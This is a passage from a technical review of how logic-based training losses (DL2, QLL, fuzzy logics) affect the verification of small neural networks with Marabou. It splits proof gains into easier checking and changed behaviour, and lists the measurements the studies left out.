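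The simplest problem with the combined objective is that the gradients of its terms can oppose each other. Stable neurons make the network linear within a box, but satisfying the specification may require it to be nonlinear there. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a robust CIFAR-10 classifier may need more unstable ReLUs than their method left. They also warn that too much weight on RS Loss reduces what the network can represent, which can lower both the true satisfaction rate and the proved share.

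A sparsity penalty should conflict less with the logic loss, since worst-case training already favors small weights. The penalty could still remove weights that the network needs to satisfy the specification.

Some conflicts may be hard to undo. If a stability penalty makes a neuron inactive throughout a box, the logic loss at any point in that box has zero gradient with respect to the neuron's incoming weights. The order of training may therefore matter. Liu and colleagues found that it did when they combined their consistency term with other methods, and they chose a different schedule for each. They trained with RS Loss alone before adding the consistency term, used the term with Madry training at first and then dropped it, and used it with TRADES throughout.

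Balancing three terms is also harder than balancing two. Xiao and colleagues searched for the RS Loss weight separately in each setting, and the weight for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 17 times the weight for MNIST at 0.1. Different logics produce losses on different scales, so a weight that suits DL2 may not suit QLL. To balance the losses, the 2025 experiments used GradNorm, which adjusts the weights during training, and the 2026 experiments used the ratio of gradient norms.

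Extending the ratio method to RS Loss could keep pushing neurons that are already safely stable. RS Loss has almost no gradient for these neurons, which is desirable because they need no further change, but rescaling would enlarge that gradient. Giving the logic and stability gradients equal lengths also wouldn't stop them from cancelling when they point in opposite directions, in which case the network would train on the prediction loss alone.

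Even a simple weight penalty is largely untested with logic losses. Flinkow and colleagues (2026) used weight decay, but too weakly to matter. Their optimizer, AdamW, shrinks each weight at every step by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the decay setting, here 0.001 × 0.0001, or one part in ten million. Training on MNIST took about 11,800 steps, so weight decay shrank the weights by only about 0.12 percent in total. Repeating the experiments with stronger decay would test the combination and take little compute.

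Another option is to apply the logic loss to computed output bounds instead of the point found by PGD. Interval-bound training works this way for robustness and optimizes the verifier's bounds directly. Cordeiro and colleagues note that such methods usually support only a limited range of specifications, and Flinkow and colleagues (2025) leave applying them to general formulas for future work.

### Input regions too large for stable neurons

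Xiao and colleagues expected sparsity and stability to help with properties other than robustness, for the same reasons, but they tested only robustness. Their expectation is reasonable for small boxes around images, but much less certain for specifications that cover a large part of the input space.

The ACAS Xu properties are of this kind. One property applies whenever the other aircraft is at least 55,948 feet away and moving at no more than 60 feet per second, while the network's own aircraft is moving at 1,145 feet per second or more. It does not restrict the other two of the five inputs, which are angles.

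For a region with different ranges for each input, a first-layer neuron's interval has a half-width of

r₁|w₁| + r₂|w₂| + … + rₙ|wₙ|

where r_j is half the range of input j. If an angle is scaled to run from −0.5 to 0.5, a weight of 1 on it adds 0.5 to the half-width. In a box of radius 0.01, the same weight would add only 0.01. A neuron that responds noticeably to the angle will therefore often switch state somewhere in the region.

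Forcing such neurons to be stable would severely limit what the network can compute. If every neuron were stable on the region, each score would be a linear function of the inputs there. A score could not be high for an aircraft straight ahead and low for one on either side, because a linear function cannot rise and then fall. An image classifier avoids this problem because it can use a different linear function in the box around each image.

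None of the experiments with logic losses measured neuron stability on ACAS Xu regions. The closest evidence comes from Tsay's networks, whose input region was the whole domain of a function. RS Loss stabilized almost none of their neurons, but a penalty with a constant slope stabilized more than half, so some stability is possible even on wide regions. A verifier can also divide the region when a network has only a few inputs. Halving the range of each of the five ACAS Xu inputs gives 32 smaller boxes, and more neurons are likely to be stable on each box than on the whole region. For these specifications, small weights and low slack may therefore be more useful training goals than stability over the whole region.

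## What verifiers find in networks trained with logic losses, and how much of the gain is easier checking

We need separate figures for refuted and undecided problems to tell how much of a logic loss's gain in proofs comes from easier checking. Flinkow and colleagues published both in 2026 for seven combinations of specification and data. In all seven, networks trained with QLL satisfied the specification more often on average than networks trained with DL2. But in most of them, roughly half or more of QLL's lead in proofs came from the verifier finishing more often.

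### Small networks and a short time limit

The study compared QLL with DL2, STL, four fuzzy logics and a baseline trained only for accuracy. QLL's setting p, which controls how sharp its "and" is, equals 5 except in one comparison below.

Flinkow and colleagues kept the networks small so that verification would be feasible. Each has two convolutional layers, with 4 and 8 channels, and a fully connected hidden layer. If the filters move two pixels at a time, the first layer has about 700 ReLUs. They trained every network for 100 epochs with the same optimizer settings, including weight decay, so weight decay can't explain why one logic gave more proofs than another.

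Most configurations have five networks, each trained from a different random seed. Marabou had a time limit of 30 seconds per problem. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, it checked a fixed random subset of the test images. The paper doesn't give the subset's size, but the reported averages are consistent with 100 images.

Training and verification used the same formula. This matters because, as Cordeiro and colleagues note, researchers have found mismatches between the property a network is trained to satisfy and the one a verifier checks, even for simple robustness properties.

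### Clothing and footwear

One specification divides Fashion-MNIST classes into clothing (T-shirts, pullovers, dresses, coats and shirts) and footwear (sandals, sneakers and ankle boots). Throughout the box, the correct class must score at least as high as every class in the other group. The specification therefore allows a network to mistake a shirt for a coat, but not for a sneaker. The table shows averages at ε = 0.1.

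| Training | Test accuracy | Proved | Undecided | Refuted | Unrefuted share | Resolution rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 87.4% | 19.0% | 1.8% | 79.2% | 20.8% | 91% |
| DL2 | 86.9% | 31.0% | 36.6% | 32.4% | 67.6% | 46% |
| STL | 87.2% | 25.8% | 35.0% | 39.2% | 60.8% | 42% |
| QLL | 85.2% | 87.2% | 12.0% | 0.8% | 99.2% | 88% |

The proved share is the unrefuted share times the resolution rate, so the ratio between two proved shares is the ratio of their unrefuted shares times the ratio of their resolution rates. The factors below are listed in that order.

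- Baseline to DL2: 1.63 = 3.25 × 0.50
- DL2 to QLL: 2.81 = 1.47 × 1.92
- Baseline to QLL: 4.59 = 4.77 × 0.96

From the baseline to DL2, the unrefuted share more than tripled while the resolution rate halved, so easier checking can't explain the extra proofs. From DL2 to QLL, both factors rose. Because they multiply, logarithms are a natural way to divide the gain between them. The resolution rate rose by a factor of 1.92 and the number of proofs by a factor of 2.81. The logarithm of 1.92 is 63 percent of the logarithm of 2.81, so the higher resolution rate accounts for more than half of the gain over DL2. Compared with the baseline, however, QLL's entire gain comes from the unrefuted share.

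The baseline figures need a correction. The proved share is 19.0 percent for every seed, although at half the radius it has a standard deviation of 11 points across seeds. The share is probably constant because the specification requires nothing for trousers and bags, the two remaining classes. The specification therefore holds automatically for about a fifth of all images, and the subset probably contains 19 of them. The next table leaves those 19 out.

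| Training | Proved | Undecided | Refuted | Unrefuted share | Resolution rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.0% | 2.2% | 97.8% | 2.2% | 0% |
| DL2 | 14.8% | 45.2% | 40.0% | 60.0% | 25% |
| QLL | 84.2% | 14.8% | 1.0% | 99.0% | 85% |

The baseline's high resolution rate came entirely from images with nothing to prove, so the apparent halving was an artifact. The conclusion that DL2 changed what the networks do still holds, because on the other images the baseline networks satisfy the specification at most 2.2 percent of the time and the DL2 networks at least 14.8 percent. From DL2 to QLL, the share of the gain from finished proofs rises to 71 percent.

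The DL2 networks satisfy the specification on between 31.0 and 67.6 percent of all the images, and the QLL networks on between 87.2 and 99.2 percent, depending on the undecided cases. Even if the specification held in every undecided case for DL2 and failed in every one for QLL, QLL would still lead by 19.6 points.

When Flinkow and colleagues used a loss built from QLL to attack every network, the attack failed on only 61.8 percent of test images for the DL2 networks. This raises the minimum for QLL's lead in true satisfaction to about 25 points, more than three times the lead's standard error, compared with a lead of 56 points in proofs.

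### Digits and misleading attacks

Gödel logic is a fuzzy logic that translates "and" to the smaller of two truth values. For classification robustness on MNIST at ε = 0.2, it looked excellent before verification, but the verifier's results did not confirm this.

| Training | Proved | Undecided | Refuted | Survived attack with own loss | Survived attack with QLL loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% | not applicable | 0.0% |
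| DL2 | 10.4% | 26.4% | 63.2% | 70.4% | 23.1% |
| Gödel | 0.0% | 0.4% | 99.6% | 94.7% | 0.3% |
| QLL | 46.0% | 30.0% | 24.0% | 67.7% | 67.8% |

In the Gödel networks, an attack based on their own training loss found no counterexample for 94.7 percent of images, yet Marabou refuted the specification for 99.6 percent. Marabou left almost no images undecided, so slow checking doesn't explain the difference. The attack failed because its loss gave it too little gradient to follow, whereas the QLL attack found counterexamples for almost all images.

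From DL2 to QLL, the unrefuted share rises 2.07-fold and the resolution rate 2.14-fold, so each accounts for about half of the gain. At half the radius, Marabou decided a larger share of cases. It proved 88.2 percent for QLL and left 0.8 percent undecided, compared with 38.6 percent proved and 12.2 percent undecided for DL2. The resolution rate accounts for only about a third of the gain at this radius, so the split depends on the radius as well as on the logic.

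Flinkow and colleagues argue that attacks predict verification results better for QLL networks, because the gap between the share of images that survive an attack and the share proved robust is consistently smaller. Part of this advantage comes from the choice of attack. On MNIST, the gap is 60 points for DL2 and 22 for QLL when each network is tested with its own logic's attack. Using the QLL attack on both networks reduces the DL2 gap to 13 points, below QLL's 22.

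### The same split for other specifications

The next table compares DL2 and QLL on the other specifications too. The last column gives the part of the gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, that comes from the resolution rate.

| Specification and data | DL2: proved, unrefuted | QLL: proved, unrefuted | Change in unrefuted share | Change in resolution rate | Part from resolution rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
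| Clothing and footwear, all images | 31.0%, 67.6% | 87.2%, 99.2% | × 1.47 | × 1.92 | 63% |
| The same, without trousers and bags | 14.8%, 60.0% | 84.2%, 99.0% | × 1.65 | × 3.44 | 71% |
| Classification robustness, MNIST | 10.4%, 36.8% | 46.0%, 76.0% | × 2.07 | × 2.14 | 51% |
| Strong classification robustness, MNIST | 24.2%, 53.4% | 93.4%, 100% | × 1.87 | × 2.06 | 54% |
| Strong classification robustness, Fashion-MNIST | 15.2%, 33.0% | 99.0%, 100% | × 3.03 | × 2.15 | 41% |
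| Never both opposite faces, dice | 13.5%, 17.9% | 69.7%, 72.1% | × 4.03 | × 1.28 | 15% |
| Exactly one of each opposite pair, dice | 3.2%, 9.7% | 14.7%, 20.6% | × 2.12 | × 2.16 | 51% |

In every row, QLL's proved share is higher than DL2's unrefuted share, so QLL would still lead on average even if every undecided DL2 case were true. The same holds for classification robustness on Fashion-MNIST, where Marabou proved 23.2 percent for QLL and left at most 12.0 percent unrefuted for DL2. Marabou proved nothing for DL2 there, so the change in resolution rate is undefined. With RS Loss on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, by contrast, proofs nearly tripled while the unrefuted share fell.

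The first of the two dice specifications forbids predicting both faces of an opposite pair. Nearly all of QLL's gain on it is in the unrefuted share, but a network can satisfy it by predicting no faces. The second specification rules this out, and QLL's proved share falls from 69.7 percent on the first to 14.7 percent on the second, or ten of the 68 test photographs. Its minimum lead over DL2 on the second is only three or four photographs, and DL2 did worse than the baseline, at 3.2 against 6.2 percent.

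QLL was not always the best logic. On the first dice specification, STL with its comparable setting had a proved share of 73.5 percent and QLL had 69.7 percent, but this difference is small compared with the variation between seeds.

### Networks that behave alike but differ in proofs

Varying the setting p gives a comparison between networks that behave almost the same. All these networks were trained with QLL on the clothing and footwear specification, and the ± figures are standard deviations across seeds.

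| p | Test accuracy | Survived QLL attack | Proved | Undecided | Resolution rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.4% | 99.4% | 97.4 ± 2.5% | 2.0% | 98% |
| 2 | 84.9% | 99.0% | 90.4 ± 12.6% | 8.2% | 92% |
| 5 | 85.2% | 99.0% | 87.2 ± 12.3% | 12.0% | 88% |
| 10 | 85.3% | 98.9% | 88.0 ± 11.4% | 10.4% | 89% |

Survival under attack varies by half a percentage point, while the proved share varies by ten points. Almost all of that difference comes from the resolution rate. Flinkow and colleagues quote the best figure, 97.4 percent, in their introduction, but their main table uses p = 5. The advantage of p = 1 over p = 5 is less than two standard errors, so it could be due to chance.

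The random seed made an even larger difference on MNIST. The QLL networks for classification robustness survived the attack on an average of 67.8 percent of images, with a standard deviation of 4.0 points. Marabou finished proofs in 30 seconds for an average of 46.0 percent, with a standard deviation of 23.2 points. Because the proof results varied so much among networks that were trained the same way and looked almost equally robust under attack, the networks must differ in margin, structure or both.

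The QLL formula suggests that margin matters for clothing and footwear. For a clothing image, the loss is

(1/p)·log(sum over footwear classes i of e^(p·(y_i − y_c)))

A small increase in the lead of y_c lowers this loss by the same amount however large the lead already is, so training never stops pushing the two groups apart. For classification robustness, the sum also includes y_c, so the push weakens once the correct class is well ahead. The resolution rates of 88 percent for clothing and footwear and 61 percent for classification robustness fit this explanation. But the second experiment also used a larger radius, and the score differences could have grown along with the bound slack. Fewer unstable neurons would also be consistent with these results.

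### High scores without correct answers

QLL's highest proved share in the table is 99.0 percent, for strong classification robustness on Fashion-MNIST. This specification requires the correct class to score at least 0.6 throughout the box. The networks misclassified 13.3 percent of test images, but the attack found no violation on any image. The correct class must therefore have scored at least 0.6 on the misclassified images, while another class scored higher.

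This supports the suspicion that training raised many scores together. When the specification required the correct class to have the highest score, the verifier proved it for 23.2 percent of the same data.

The name comes from a setting in which the requirement is strong. In *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021) point out that when the outputs are probabilities, a threshold above 0.5 guarantees the correct class, because the probabilities add up to 1. The networks in the 2026 study output raw scores, which can all be high at once, so a threshold doesn't guarantee the correct class.

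### How far to trust the split

The resolution rates above divide one average by another, because the published results don't list individual networks. Averaging each network's rate could give a different answer. For example, if one network has 10 proofs and no undecided problems, and another has 50 of each, dividing the totals gives 60/110, or 55 percent, but the average of the two rates is 75 percent.

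Results vary widely between seeds, especially for DL2, whose proved share on MNIST classification robustness has a mean of 10.4 percent and a standard deviation of 21.6 points. QLL's minimum lead there is only 9 points, which could easily arise by chance with five seeds. The evidence for a real improvement is much stronger for clothing and footwear.

The split between easier checking and changed behavior also depends on the verifier and the time limit. Thirty seconds is short, and another verifier might finish many of the undecided problems. A better verifier would close much of the gap in proofs if most of DL2's undecided specifications are true. If most are false, DL2's unrefuted share would fall, and more of QLL's gain would turn out to be a real change in behavior.

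The resolution rate reflects more than how easy a network's structure makes it to verify, because wider margins also raise the rate. The rate can fall when a training method adds borderline cases to the unrefuted share, because these take longer to prove than the cases that already held comfortably.

DL2 might also have done better with different settings. Flinkow and colleagues gave every logic loss the same influence relative to the prediction loss instead of tuning it for each logic. *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* (Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan, 2023) found that this balance is hard to tune and strongly affects how well a logic works. *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) argues that experimental comparisons can't give a clear, principled answer about how to design a suitable logic.

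### Training for a stricter property

The 2021 experiments by Casadio and colleagues used even smaller networks, with a single hidden layer of 30 ReLUs. They trained with DL2 losses and ran Marabou on 200 test images from Fashion-MNIST and 200 from a set of German traffic signs. Their losses encoded three properties, each on a box of radius 0.1:

- **Strong classification robustness** requires the correct class to score above 0.52.
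- **Standard robustness** allows the output to change by at most 10.
- **Lipschitz robustness** allows the output to change by at most 10 times the change in the input.

The columns of the next table give the property used in training, and the rows give the property that Marabou checked.

| Data and property checked | Baseline | Strong classification | Standard | Lipschitz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
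| Fashion-MNIST, classification robustness | 1.5% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 34.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, standard robustness | 0.5% | 1.0% | 65.8% | 100.0% |
| Traffic signs, classification robustness | 0.5% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 4.5% |
| Traffic signs, standard robustness | 0.0% | 0.0% | 24.0% | 97.0% |

Training for Lipschitz robustness gave more proofs of standard robustness than training for standard robustness itself, because the Lipschitz condition is stricter. At the edge of the box, it allows the output to change by 10 × 0.1 = 1, while standard robustness allows 10. A network that comes close to meeting the Lipschitz condition therefore meets the standard one with plenty of room, which should make standard robustness true more often and easier to prove.

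Marabou proved every specification for the Lipschitz network on Fashion-MNIST, so the true satisfaction rate on those images was 100 percent. The other figures are harder to interpret because Casadio and colleagues give neither an undecided share nor running times. The baseline's 0.5 percent could reflect counterexamples, timeouts or both, and the two-factor split requires knowing which. Another figure, 65.8 percent, isn't a whole number of images out of 200, perhaps because the calculation left out some problems that timed out.

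With Lipschitz training, Marabou also proved classification robustness for 34.0 percent of Fashion-MNIST images, up from 1.5 percent, although the training didn't target that property. A flatter network may really keep its classification on more images. It may also have smaller weights and tighter bounds, which would let Marabou finish more often.

Marabou didn't prove Lipschitz robustness for any image, even on the networks trained for it. Casadio and colleagues conclude that such properties are not yet feasible for verifiers like Marabou. That suggests Marabou timed out, but the table lists only proofs, so the networks may instead have violated the property on every image.

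### A drone controller that stopped timing out

The glider controllers that Flinkow and colleagues trained in 2025 had undergone only random tests and attacks. In *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control*, Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2025) ran Marabou on some of them. One property requires the drone to pitch down whenever it is at least a distance y* above its path. A smaller y* makes the requirement stricter, so the researchers looked for the smallest value at which Marabou could prove the property.

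| Training | Smallest y* with a proof |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 46 |
| Smoothness penalty | 30 |
| DL2 | 30 |
| Gödel logic | 27 |

Both logics improved on ordinary training, but the networks had been trained for y* = 2. Kessler and colleagues say that guarantees at such large distances are useless in practice. Results had looked much better in the 2025 attacks on a similar property, where 98.4 percent of cases survived with either DL2 or fuzzy logic, against 34.4 percent for the baseline. But those attacks searched regions around individual flight states, while Marabou had to cover the whole range of the training data.

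All the networks had the same threshold on two other properties. The paper doesn't report whether proofs below the thresholds failed because of counterexamples or timeouts. It notes that the networks differed in structure, so the effect of the logic losses is unclear.

A second test compared two networks with the same structure, one of which was trained in the ordinary way. For the other, Kessler and colleagues found an adversarial point near each training example, divided the change in output by the change in input, and added the largest such ratio to the loss. This penalizes the same quantity as a Lipschitz logic loss, though it isn't translated from a logical formula. Marabou then checked how much the output could change within 0.01 (in normalized units) of each training point.

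| Output change allowed | Ordinary training | Smoothness penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | timed out | 0% |
| 0.01 | timed out | 13.6% |
| 0.1 | timed out | 92.5% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

"Timed out" means that Marabou ran out of time before it checked 100 training points. For the network trained with the penalty, it checked 100 points in every row. In the first row, that network satisfied the property at none of them, so a higher satisfaction rate can't explain why checking finished. This is the most direct sign in these studies that a property-based penalty can make a network easier to check.

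This is still weak evidence, because the test compares only one network of each kind, and the two may not control the drone equally well. The networks are also tiny, with 11 ReLUs each, or 22 after the researchers joined two copies so that Marabou could compare their outputs. Timeouts on problems this small may be due more to the solver or the encoding than to the networks, and Kessler and colleagues mention unresolved problems with Marabou.

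### What these studies left unmeasured

None of the three verification studies counted unstable neurons or reported how many weights were zero or how large the weights were, so they can't show whether a logic loss made a network structurally easier to check. For the 2026 networks, these measurements would require no new training if the trained weights are still available, and interval bounds take little compute.

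Counting unstable neurons wouldn't be enough to show how much of the gain comes from easier checking. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) tests five leading verifiers on 225 artificial problems with known answers. The share of unstable neurons had little effect on the timeout rate when a second measure of difficulty, called effective gradient dimension, was small.

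Margins are also missing. For each proved specification, the verifier's final lower bound would give a guaranteed margin, and an attack would give an upper estimate of the true margin. Comparing these with the verifier's first, loose bound would show whether QLL's proofs finished because the margins were wider or the bounds were tighter.

Running times would help even where no problem timed out. Flinkow and colleagues report only a total of about 8 days and 19 hours for all their verification, so a network whose proofs take one second looks the same in their tables as one whose proofs take 29 seconds.

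Results for individual images would show how many of QLL's extra proofs replaced counterexamples, as they did in Baninajjar and colleagues' Marabou test. The real improvement would be at least that number, but the published averages don't show it.

The 2026 study also lacks an adversarially trained network without a logic loss, which would help separate the effect of the formula from that of the worst-case search. The comparison between DL2 and QLL is fair in this respect because both use the search. The study doesn't include a comparison with certified training either. Cordeiro and colleagues call logic losses the weakest form of property-based training and say that certified methods give stronger guarantees.

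The three verification studies come from a small group of researchers and all used one verifier, Marabou. Ekaterina Komendantskaya is an author of all three. Capucci and colleagues cite the same 2026 experiments when they report that none of the most popular logics turned a low loss into good verification results, so this is not independent evidence.
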